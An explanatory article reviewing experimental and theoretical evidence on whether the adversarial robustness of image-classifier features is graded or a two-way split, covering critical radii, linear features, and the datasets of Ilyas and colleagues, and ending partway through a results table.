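# Is the robustness of neural network features graded or all-or-nothing? The experimental evidence

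## What makes a feature robust, and how the two-way split arose

Image classifiers are programs that assign a label, such as "frog" or "truck", to a picture. Most are neural networks, which learn from many labelled examples. A network passes the pixels of a picture through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the numbers in the layer before it. The last step is a linear classifier, which uses the numbers in the *representation layer*. For each label, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products, then it picks the label with the highest total. Each number in the representation layer is the output, or activation, of one neuron. A *feature* is a function that takes an image and returns a number that a classifier can use to predict the label, so each of these neurons computes a feature.

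Someone who knows the weights of a network of this sort can make it mislabel a picture, often with high confidence, through changes too small for people to notice. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. An influential 2019 account traced many adversarial examples to the features that networks learn. In this account, a feature is robust if it still indicates the right label after small alterations. A non-robust feature predicts the label well on ordinary pictures, but a tiny alteration can make it indicate the wrong one. Researchers have used the two terms ever since. It is a further question whether they name two kinds of feature or divide a continuous range at a convenient point, and working out what evidence would settle this takes some care.

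### Perturbations and adversarial training

Studies of adversarial examples limit how much an adversary may change a picture, because an adversary with no limit could turn any picture into any other. A colour image of 32×32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. A *perturbation* δ is a list of 3,072 changes, one for each value. Researchers mostly measure its size in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The *perturbation radius* ε is the largest size the adversary may use in the chosen norm. Under an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, every value may change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary digital image.

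To find a damaging perturbation, an attacker usually runs projected gradient descent. The attacker works out which change to the pixels would most quickly raise the network's loss (its penalty for wrong answers), takes a small step that way, pulls the result back inside the permitted radius if it has strayed outside, and repeats. *Adversarial training* builds this attack into learning. At every step the attack perturbs the current batch of images as harmfully as it can, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

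E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss, x an image, y its label and E the average over the dataset. The ε in this formula is the network's *training radius*. A standard network is the special case ε = 0.

### Usefulness, robust usefulness and the critical radius

Most later work has kept the definitions that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take the simplest case, with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature f so that over the dataset it averages zero and has a variance of one. A feature is *useful* if, for some ρ above zero,

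E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

In words, the feature tends to be positive on images of one class and negative on images of the other. After the rescaling this correlation cannot exceed 1. For *robust usefulness*, an adversary steps in before anyone reads off the feature:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

For each image, the adversary chooses the permitted perturbation that pushes the feature furthest towards the wrong label. If the inequality still holds for some γ above zero, the feature is robust. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful but non-robust if it is useful on unaltered images but the inequality fails for every γ ≥ 0. Under attack, such a feature points to the wrong label on average. Ilyas and colleagues state the condition for any set of permitted perturbations; Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) give the form with an explicit ℓ2 radius in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not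 So Weird*.

Two of the numbers here, ε and γ, describe nothing in the feature or the data. The researcher picks them. To see how much hangs on the choice, hold one feature fixed and let ε grow. At ε = 0 robust usefulness equals plain usefulness. A larger radius only gives the adversary more options, so the resulting curve never rises. It also starts out above zero for any useful neuron in an ordinary network, since activations change continuously with the pixels: if an activation never moves by more than L per unit of perturbation, the curve at radius ε is at least ρ − Lε. At a very large radius, on the other hand, the adversary can swap the image for any other image at all. The feature averages zero, so some image always puts it on the wrong side, and the curve lies below zero. Somewhere in between it crosses. The radius at which robust usefulness falls to zero is the feature's *critical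 radius*. (For features that are linear in the pixels the curve is a straight line, as Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, which makes the critical radius easy to calculate exactly.)

Every useful feature of this sort is therefore robust at some radii and non-robust at others, so calling a feature "robust" is incomplete without specifying the radius.

The choice of radius and threshold can reverse which of two features counts as robust. Suppose feature A has a usefulness of 0.6 and loses 0.5 for every unit of radius, while feature B starts at 0.3 and loses 0.1. Their critical radii are 1.2 and 3. At radius 0.5, A keeps a correlation of 0.35 and B keeps 0.25, so a researcher who requires γ = 0.3 will call A robust and B non-robust. At radius 2, A's correlation is negative and B's is still 0.1, so a researcher who requires γ = 0.05 will call B robust and A non-robust.

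Such crossings are common among whole classifiers, where they are easier to measure. Göpfert and Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing the single radius with a curve that gives, for every ε, the share of inputs on which some perturbation within ε causes an error. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, drew these curves for networks from four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 images in ten classes. Adversarial training did best of the four at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, with errors on 38% of images, but worst at 8/255, with errors on 92%. Risse and colleagues also found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences gave results for only one radius. They found no stated reasons for the customary radii.

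Researchers who study classifiers have partly moved to measuring robustness across a range of perturbation sizes. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, lists among its measures plots of accuracy against perturbation radius and a binary search for the smallest perturbation that makes a network misclassify a given image. Research on features still relies more on a single bound. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), which applies later tests of non-robust features to biomedical images, defines robust and non-robust features at one small bound and gives 4/255 as a common value. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), the share of a network's features that qualify as robust changes with the cut-off, although the paper uses disturbances such as noise and fog rather than adversarial perturbations.

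### The toy problem behind the dichotomy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) divided features into two kinds before the definitions existed. They did so in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, while explaining why adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. They used an invented classification problem in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₁, equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and its opposite otherwise. There are also d other inputs, where d is large, and each is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with variance one.

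With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak input is nearly useless alone, but their average predicts the label with more than 99% accuracy because the noise cancels and the small signal does not. An adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak input by 0.06 towards the wrong label. Each then centres on −0.03 times the label instead of +0.03, and the accuracy of the average drops below 1%. The same shift barely changes x₁, which is either +1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues called x₁ robust and the weak inputs non-robust. They also proved that, in this problem, any classifier with near-perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs has low accuracy under attack. If p is 95%, a classifier that misclassifies a share q of unaltered inputs is right on at most a share 19q under attack, so 99% accuracy without an adversary allows at most 19% with one.

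Ilyas and colleagues later described this model as containing "a dichotomy between robust and non-robust features", and the critical radii show why. The correlation of x₁ with the label is 0.9, and an ℓ∞ adversary can subtract ε from it, so its critical radius is 0.9. The critical radius of each weak input, and of their average, is 0.03, which is thirty times smaller. This gap can widen with more inputs, because η can shrink as d grows. Nothing lies in the gap because the model has only these two kinds of input. That is fine for a model built to prove a trade-off, but it means the model is not evidence that real features divide in the same way.

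A small experiment on real data in the same paper looks rather different. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, with single pixels as the features. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, whereas the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. Training standard classifiers on only the better-correlated pixels also produced robustness. As they included more pixels, accuracy on unaltered images rose and robustness fell. The cut-off in this experiment is a point in a ranking of pixels by correlation, and the experimenter can move it.

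Researchers still build the gap between robust and non-robust features into artificial data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) aims to reproduce the taxonomy of Ilyas and colleagues in a synthetic dataset by giving robust features an amplitude of 6.0 and non-robust features 0.2.

### The datasets of Ilyas and colleagues

The 2019 account became influential because it went beyond toy problems. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to show that ordinary image datasets contain both robust and non-robust features that are useful. Nobody can delete a feature from a photograph directly, so they used trained networks to do it indirectly. They worked with CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of the ImageNet photograph collection into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish.

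To build their robust dataset, Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common network design, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For each training image x, they recorded the activations in the network's representation layer. They then drew another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its activations as close as possible to those of x. They gave the resulting *robustified image* the label of x. Because the starting image was chosen at random, its features have no connection with the label of x, so the only useful features in the robustified image should be the ones the robust network uses. This assumes that gradient descent leaves all other features unchanged, which they could not check because they had no access to those features.

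They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way, with no adversary. It labelled 85.4% of the original test images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 48.2% at radius 0.25 and 21.9% at radius 0.5. A network trained in the standard way on the original images scores 95.3% without an adversary, 4.5% at radius 0.25 and 0% at 0.5. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the images from the activations of a standard network instead. Training on those gave 87.7% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% at either radius. Changing only the training data had therefore produced substantial robustness, though well short of the adversarially trained network's 70.9% accuracy at radius 0.5.

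By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues designed the two relabelled datasets to leave only non-robust features useful. For each image they chose a target label, at random in one dataset and always the next class in the list in the other. They then perturbed the image, within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, until a standard network assigned it the target label, and stored the perturbed image with that label. To a person the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. For example, a picture that still clearly shows a dog may be labelled "frog". Finally, they trained new networks on these datasets and tested them on the original test images with the true labels.

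| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The networks had evidently learned something true about frogs from pictures of dogs, and only the perturbation linked those pictures to frogs.

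The dataset labelled by a fixed rule is needed because a network trained on random labels could still learn from robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain this in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to published comments. Imagine a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an adversary who can change it by up to 0.1. The feature is certainly robust. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but the perturbation then moves it by up to 0.1 towards the target class, and a network might learn from that small shift. Under the fixed rule, the robust features of a dog picture consistently indicate "dog" while the assigned label is consistently something else, so a network that relies on them will learn the wrong association and fail on the test images. The 43.7% accuracy achieved with this dataset must therefore come from features that the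 perturbation did reverse.

Another control supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues made the fixed-rule perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the new network's accuracy on the true labels fell to 5.8%. It had instead learned the rule, and agreed with the shifted labels on 65.5% of test images, compared with 16.2% when the perturbations came from a standard network.

These are strong results, and they establish that a perturbation of length 0.5 can overturn some useful features. They do not establish that there are two kinds of feature, because the same results could arise if critical radii were spread evenly from 0.01 to 2. A perturbation of length 0.5 could still overturn features whose critical radius is below 0.5 and would fail, on average, against the rest. A new network could still learn from the overturned features and reach a respectable accuracy. Each construction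 uses one radius per dataset, so it sorts features into those below the radius and those above it, but does not show how many lie close to it. The loophole in the random-label dataset even hints that robustness is a matter of degree. A robust feature leaks into the labels because a perturbation moves it, though not far enough to overturn it.

None of this counts against the main thesis of Ilyas and colleagues, that networks are vulnerable partly because they use fragile features that really do predict the label. That thesis requires fragile features to exist, but it can hold even if there is no gap in robustness between them and other features.

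### Three claims about a spectrum

Discussions of the two-way split tend to run together three claims that call for different evidence.

*Radius dependence* is the claim that whether a feature counts as robust depends on ε. The falling curve already proves this, and further experiments could add little. Even authors who use the two-way vocabulary sometimes describe robustness this way. Springer and colleagues, for example, suggest that networks trained at larger radii begin to ignore some useful features that are robust at smaller ε. Radius dependence is also compatible with there being two kinds of features. If half of all features had critical radii near 0.01 and the other half near 1, the labels would still change if ε moved far enough.

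*Absence of a gap* is a claim about how features are distributed. If features come in two kinds, a histogram of their critical radii, or of some other robustness score, should have two humps with a valley between them. The share of features that count as robust should then hardly change as ε moves through the valley, and a radius there would be a natural boundary. If features lie on a spectrum, the histogram has no valley, the share falls steadily as ε grows, and no radius is a better boundary than its neighbours.

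This claim makes sense only for a definite collection of features. A feature can be any function of the image, so a robust feature can be mixed with a fragile one in any proportion. For linear features, the critical radius of the mixture varies continuously between those of the two features, so there is no gap among all possible functions. Goh used such a mixture to expose a flaw in the definition. A useful robust feature blended with a fragile one that predicts nothing can count as "useful and non-robust", even though only the robust part is useful. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this criticism of the definition but replied that such blends cannot explain their results, because the perturbation would reverse only the non-predictive part, and a network trained on the fixed-rule dataset would then fail on the test images. Whether there is a gap is therefore an interesting question only for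 the features that trained networks actually compute, or those that some stated procedure picks out.

*A distinctive middle* is the boldest of the three claims. It holds that moderately robust features have properties that neither very robust nor very fragile features share. For instance, they might transfer better from one network to another. If only two kinds of feature exist, a network that seems to sit in the middle must be using a mix of both, and the simplest expectation is that any measurement of it will fall between the values for networks at the two ends. If robustness is a spectrum, measurements could instead peak or dip partway along it.

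A peak at a middling radius is some evidence for a distinctive middle, but a blend of two kinds can also produce a peak if the quantity measured benefits from having some of each. The evidence is better if the experimenter can rule out a blend. The absence of a peak would be evidence against a distinctive middle, but it would leave open whether there is a gap, because a property can also change steadily from one end of a spectrum to the other without peaking.

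### Reading the radii

Most experiments on the middle of the range train networks at several radii and measure each network as a whole, rather than scoring features one by one. A network's training radius does not tell us the critical radii of its features, though Springer and colleagues come close to treating it that way when they count the features of an adversarially trained network as robust by definition. Adversarial training lowers the loss of the whole classifier but sets no minimum for the robust usefulness of any single neuron. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues is not fully robust even as a whole, since its accuracy falls from 90.8% to 70.9% at its own training radius. A standard network has a training radius of 0 but may still have features with large critical radii. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) note in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that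 such networks can rely on a mixture of robust and non-robust features.

Radii from different studies also need converting before they can be compared. An ℓ2 radius limits the total length of the change, and a larger image can spread that change over more values. Dividing the radius by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change per value. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1/32 on a 32×32 colour image is about 0.14/255 per value. A radius of 0.1 on a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, is about 0.07/255. The second radius is about three times as large but permits about half as much change per value. Both changes are far smaller than a single brightness step. The radius of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 is about 2.3/255 per value, and their radius of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, at the usual 224×224 size, is about 2.0/255,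 so the two permit similar changes per value.

No exact conversion exists between norms. On a 32×32 colour image, an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 4/255 can change every value by that amount at once, which makes a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.87. An ℓ2 adversary with radius 0.5 cannot make a perturbation that long, but it can change one value by half of its full range, which the ℓ∞ adversary cannot do. Two adversaries that change each value by the same amount are also not necessarily equally strong on different datasets. Risse and colleagues argue that what counts as a small perturbation depends on the data as well as on the norm.

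## Linear features, where robustness can be calculated exactly

The critical radius of a neuron deep inside a network is hard to measure because an attack may miss the worst perturbation, which makes the neuron look more robust than it is. For features that are linear in the pixels, a formula gives the worst perturbation. In a comment published in 2019 on the account of Ilyas and colleagues, Goh used this formula to look for useful non-robust features in CIFAR-10.

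### Splitting robust usefulness into two terms

Write an image as a list x of pixel values, shifted so that each averages zero over the dataset. A linear feature multiplies every value by a weight from a list a and adds up the products, which gives aᵀx. Dividing by the standard deviation of aᵀx, written ‖a‖_Σ, gives the feature a variance of one:

f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ

Now an adversary adds a perturbation δ. Because f is linear, y·f(x + δ) equals y·f(x) + y·f(δ). The adversary has no influence over the first term, and the second does not depend on the image, so the same attack (up to its sign) is the worst one for every image in the dataset. The lowest value that aᵀδ can reach within radius ε is −ε‖a‖_*. Here ‖a‖_* is the *dual norm* of a, defined as the largest value of aᵀδ over all perturbations of size one. Averaging over the dataset gives Goh's decomposition:

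robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ

The first term is the feature's correlation with the label. Goh calls the second its non-robustness. Setting the whole expression to zero and solving for ε gives the critical radius:

critical radius = E[ y · f(x) ] · ‖a‖_Σ / ‖a‖_*

For an ℓ2 adversary, the dual norm is also the ℓ2 norm, so if a has length one, the critical radius is the correlation times the standard deviation. A linear feature can therefore be robust because it predicts the label well or because images vary a lot along its direction.

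The same formula also describes a distance. The correlation already contains a division by ‖a‖_Σ, which cancels, leaving E[y · aᵀx] / ‖a‖_*. With two classes of equal size, such as trucks and frogs, and a direction of length one, this is half the distance between the average truck and the average frog along that direction. An adversary who can move every image that far can make the two averages meet along it.

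For an ℓ∞ adversary, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. A single-pixel feature has a weight of 1 on that pixel and 0 on the rest, so its critical radius is E[y · xᵢ]. Tsipras and colleagues arrived at this rule in their experiment on handwritten 5s and 7s, where they expected a pixel to help a robust classifier only if |E[y · xᵢ]| was at least ε, the adversary's radius. The threshold in their experiment was therefore 0.2, and a different radius would have given a different threshold.

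### Three features at three radii

Take an ℓ2 adversary and three directions of length one, named here for how widely images spread along them.

| Feature | Standard deviation | Correlation with label | Critical radius | Robust usefulness at ε = 0.01 | at ε = 0.1 | at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
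| Narrow | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −4.80 |

(Values below −1 are possible because the rescaling fixes the variance of a feature on unaltered images only. An adversary with radius 0.5 can push the narrow feature five standard deviations in the wrong direction.)

At a radius of 0.01 all three features are robust, so a researcher testing only that radius would conclude that this dataset has no non-robust features. At 0.1 the narrow feature becomes non-robust. At 0.5 the medium feature does too, and only the wide feature is still robust.

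### Trucks and frogs

Goh then calculated both terms for real images, using the CIFAR-10 task of telling trucks from frogs. As features, Goh used the singular vectors of the data, which are mutually perpendicular directions in pixel space whose activations are uncorrelated over the dataset. The first is the direction along which images vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and images hardly vary along the last few.

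Goh plotted each direction's usefulness against its robustness, measured as ‖a‖_Σ/‖a‖, with both axes logarithmic. The points range from directions that are both useful and robust to high-frequency directions, which pick up fine detail and are less useful and less robust. The features Goh was looking for, with high usefulness and low robustness, are "conspicuously absent". Some of the weak directions would still technically count as useful but non-robust, because the definition treats any feature with a correlation above zero as useful.

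The critical radius is the product of the two plotted quantities, so on logarithmic axes all features with the same critical radius lie on one diagonal line. Choosing ε means choosing one of these lines to separate robust features from non-robust ones. Usefulness and robustness decline together here, which spreads the critical radii out more than either quantity alone. As ε grows, the line moves across the range and more and more features become non-robust. This is the pattern expected of a spectrum, although Goh plotted only one pair of classes and did not test whether the points thin out anywhere in the range.

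Later theory is compatible with both graded and all-or-nothing robustness. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, analysed linear classifiers on artificial data whose features come in blocks, each with its own variance and exposure to attack. With two blocks, one strong and one weak, the model has two kinds of feature. If each block holds one feature and the variances fall off as a power law, the features form a continuous range. Tanner and colleagues point out that real images have power-law statistics, which is a reason to expect a continuous range in pixel data.

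Adversarial training need not treat linear features as two groups either. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a problem in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points and the classifier has to learn the average and the spread of the clouds. Standard training learns the true values. Training against an ℓ2 adversary still learns the true averages but overestimates the spread. Along a direction with variance s², the learned variance is

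s²/2 + 1/λ + √( s²/λ + s⁴/4 )

where 1/λ is zero without an adversary and grows with the radius. The classifier's weight on a direction is inversely proportional to the learned variance. Suppose 1/λ is 0.01 and the standard deviations within each class are 2, 0.5 and 0.1. The weights then shrink by 0.5%, 7% and 62%. Every direction loses some weight, the narrow ones lose most, and there is no cut-off anywhere. The sharp threshold of Tsipras and colleagues comes from their use of the ℓ∞ norm. Against an ℓ∞ adversary a linear classifier pays a penalty proportional to the sum of its absolute weights, and penalties of that form are well known for pushing small weights all the way to zero. A robust classifier that drops some features entirely is therefore not a sign of a gap in the data.

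### Building the missing features

Since the singular vectors included no useful but fragile features, Goh built some by combining them, in two different ways.

The first method is an ensemble. Goh took all the singular vectors below a threshold of robustness, gave each a plus or minus sign so that it pointed towards the correct class, added them up and rescaled the sum. The idea comes from the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the average of thousands of weak inputs predicts the label almost perfectly. In an ℓ2 example, suppose 16 uncorrelated directions each have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.09. Their sum has a correlation of 0.36, because adding them multiplies the useful part by 16 but the standard deviation by only 4. The ensemble's critical radius is 0.36 × 0.15, or 0.054, compared with about 0.014 for each member. It is more robust than its members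 but still fragile compared with a single wide direction of similar usefulness. Goh thought this construction was the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The other method mixes a robust useful feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing:

(1 − α) · a_non-robust + α · a_robust

In this example, the robust part is the wide feature from the table above. The fragile part is a direction at right angles to it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and no correlation with either the wide feature or the label. With α = 0.05, the wide feature contributes 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to the spread of the mixture and the fragile part contributes 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so their combined standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.095²), or about 0.138. Only the wide feature is correlated with the label, so the mixture's covariance with the label is 0.05 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.05, and its usefulness is 0.05/0.138, or about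 0.36. The length of the mixed direction is √(0.05² + 0.95²), or about 0.951, so the critical radius is 0.05/0.951, or about 0.053.

The mixture has lost only about a quarter of the wide feature's usefulness, but its critical radius is nineteen times smaller. This is possible because the two parts contribute almost equally to the activation, while nearly all of the direction's length in pixel space lies along the fragile part, where a small push has a large effect. Other weights give other critical radii:

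| Weight α on the wide feature | Usefulness | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.053 |
| 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.020 |

Both columns change continuously with α, so some mixture has any critical radius one cares to name between 0 and 1.

The definition does not distinguish such mixtures from genuinely fragile features. The mixture with α = 0.05 has almost the same two scores as the ensemble of 16 weak directions, and the mixture with α = 0.02 has scores close to those of the narrow feature. But the fragile part of each mixture is useless for prediction, whereas every direction in the ensemble is predictive. Goh called the mixing "cross contamination" and left finding a concise definition that separates the two cases as an open problem.

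### The choice of basis

Goh's constructions show that robustness scores depend on which combinations of pixels count as features. For linear features and an ℓ2 adversary, this dependence can be calculated exactly. The critical radius of a direction of length one is the component, along that direction, of a fixed vector equal to half the difference between the two class averages. If the features are a full set of perpendicular directions of length one, the squares of their critical radii add up to the squared length of that vector. Depending on which directions are chosen, the radii can take any values that satisfy this constraint.

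Suppose the wide, medium and narrow features are the only three directions in the data. Their critical radii of 1, 0.15 and 0.02 form a vector of length 1.01. One rotation of the three directions produces three features with a critical radius of 0.58 each, all robust at ε = 0.5. Another produces one feature with a critical radius of 1.01 and two useless ones. With more directions, a researcher could just as easily produce critical radii that form two well-separated clusters or an even spread. The data are the same in every case, and a linear classifier can compute the same functions from any of these sets of features.

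A histogram of critical radii thus depends partly on which features are chosen. The features in Goh's plot are not arbitrary, because apart from ties in the singular values, the singular vectors are the only perpendicular directions with uncorrelated activations, so the data determine them once the pixel scale is fixed. But single pixels could just as reasonably be treated as the features of an image, and they will generally have different scores. The best reason to prefer one list would be that trained networks actually use the features on it.

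### Do trained networks use such mixtures?

Goh's argument proves that mixtures are possible and that the definition allows them, but it contains no evidence that any network computes them. Engstrom and colleagues replied that useless fragile parts could not explain the results on the fixed-rule dataset.

To apply this argument to the numbers above, suppose there are two classes, the fixed rule swaps their labels, and the adversary perturbs every image by 0.1 towards the swapped label. If the original network relied on the mixture with α = 0.05, nearly all of the perturbation goes into the useless direction, where it moves the image by one standard deviation. Along the wide direction, where the class averages lie at +1 and −1, the image moves by only 0.005. The wide feature still matches the original label, while the useless direction now predicts the swapped one. A new network trained on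 these images will learn to use both, with the wide feature reversed. On real test images the useless direction doesn't help and the reversed wide feature is harmful, so the new network should do worse than chance.

If the original network relied on the ensemble, the perturbation moves the image by 0.025 along each of the 16 directions. This is more than the 0.0135 between each class average and the midpoint, so each direction now points to the assigned label. Because these directions do predict the label on real images, what the new network learns from them will carry over to the test set. This is what happened with the networks of Ilyas and colleagues. Goh acknowledged this in the original comment and found it surprising that the experiment could separate two cases that the definition could not. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and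 colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and another commenter, Preetum Nakkiran, each started out as sceptics and reproduced the experiment's result with their own code. Five years later, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) called it the prevailing hypothesis that perturbations look like noise but contain class-specific features.

I think it would be a mistake to read more into the reply than this.

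The reply rules out useless fragile parts as the explanation of one experiment. Networks may still contain such parts, and the reply does not address mixtures whose fragile part is predictive.

There is theoretical evidence for mixtures of that second sort. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied artificial data in which each input combines a few patterns from a large dictionary. They proved that standard training of a two-layer network gives many neurons a large weight on a single pattern, which is robust, and tiny weights on almost all the others. They call the tiny weights a dense mixture. This mixture barely responds to natural inputs, which each contain few patterns, but a small perturbation spread across all the patterns changes its response a lot. Gradient descent adds the dense mixture because its direction correlates with the label, unlike the useless component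 in Goh's example. Adversarial training removes most of the dense mixture and leaves the rest of the neuron in place. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li found that adversarially training AlexNet and ResNet-34 after standard training changed the direction of most neurons' weights only a little.

If real networks work like this, a neuron's critical radius would depend on how much dense mixture it contains. Critical radii could then vary across the whole range even if the neurons' components came in only two kinds, so the scores of individual neurons need careful interpretation. The theorem does not predict such a spread, because it gives the neurons dense mixtures of roughly similar size.

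Other work suggests that mixing is common because networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. The features then have to overlap, so disturbing one disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed that this interference is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images because the perturbations encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". The reply to Goh does not rule this out, because every part of such a combination is predictive. Gorton and Lewis also compared ResNet-18 networks with ℓ2 training radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct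 a layer's activations from a small number of active features, and these did better on the more robust networks. This is evidence that features overlap less as the training radius grows, but it is indirect because nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a real network.

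## Test images rebuilt from the features of networks trained at different radii

No formula gives the critical radius of a neuron deep inside a network, so Springer and colleagues tested robustness indirectly in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They trained networks at ten different radii, rebuilt test images from the features of each one, and had other networks classify the rebuilt images. A network that labels these images correctly must respond to something that the rebuilding put into them. The scores change gradually with the training radius, as expected if robustness were a spectrum. But the radius applies to a whole network, and some of the scores have explanations that do not depend on how robust its individual features are.

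### Rebuilding the images

Springer and colleagues applied to test images the procedure that Ilyas and colleagues had used to make robustified training images. They started from a random test image, such as a truck, and used gradient descent to bring its activations in a network trained at radius ε (the source network) as close as possible to those of a target image, such as a frog. On CIFAR-10 they took 400 steps and set no limit on how much the image could change. They labeled the result with the target's class, "frog".

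They built one such test set for each training radius, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-9, which has the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet in pictures shrunk to 64×64 pixels. The radii, measured in the ℓ2 norm, were 0, 1/256, and then successive doublings up to 1.

How far the starting image has to move depends on the source network. A linear feature's critical radius is half the distance between the class averages, so moving an image from one average to the other along that feature takes a change of only 0.04 if the critical radius is 0.02, but 2 if it is 1. If the source network's activations respond to fragile features, descent can therefore reach the target activations after a change too small to notice. The paper's example images fit this prediction. Those rebuilt from networks trained at small radii still look like their starting image, and the target becomes visible only at larger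 radii. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found the same with ImageNet photographs. Images rebuilt from standard networks were almost indistinguishable from the starting image, while those from networks trained at radius 3 had the fins and texture of the fish in the target image.

### Classifiers trained on non-robust features

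Four networks classified each test set. One was a standard network, and another was adversarially trained at radius 1/2 for CIFAR-10 and radius 1 for ImageNet-9. Springer and colleagues trained the other two to learn non-robust features, using relabelled datasets like those of Ilyas and colleagues.

The *zero-robust classifier* learns from images that an attack has perturbed, within a radius of 0.5, towards the class they are labelled with. For CIFAR-10, Springer and colleagues made ten versions of every training image, one for each class, so robust features should have almost no correlation with the label.

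The remaining correlation comes from *robust feature leakage*, the small shift towards the new label that the perturbation gives robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much accuracy this can produce. Goh took the ten features of an adversarially trained linear classifier for CIFAR-10, whose robustness at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 can be certified by calculation, and trained a new linear classifier on these features alone. The new classifier, trained on the randomly relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues, labelled 23.5% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Goh concluded that robust features account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. The 88% seems to be the wrong comparison, since it matches the result of Ilyas and colleagues for Restricted ImageNet, while their CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%. Guessing would have scored 10%. Even so, the leak is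 substantial, and it is a lower bound because a deep network could exploit robust features that a linear one cannot. When Ilyas and colleagues made the random-label perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which should leave few non-robust features to learn from, a new network still reached 25.2%.

The *negative-robust classifier* controls for this leak. It is trained on images perturbed towards the next class in the list and relabelled as that class, which makes robust features misleading. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.81% after training on the corresponding dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, below the 10% expected from guessing. Any score above chance by a negative-robust classifier should therefore come from non-robust features. The score may understate their contribution, because the misleading robust features lower it.

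### Scores on the rebuilt images

These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 images that each network labelled correctly:

| Test images | Standard network | Network trained at radius 1/2 | Zero-robust | Negative-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1 | 86.5 | 46.8 | 21.9 |
| Rebuilt at radius 0 | 58.3 | 9.93 | 38.8 | 31.8 |
| 1/256 | 77.3 | 9.97 | 35.1 | 15.8 |
| 1/128 | 81.4 | 9.96 | 26.1 | 14.6 |
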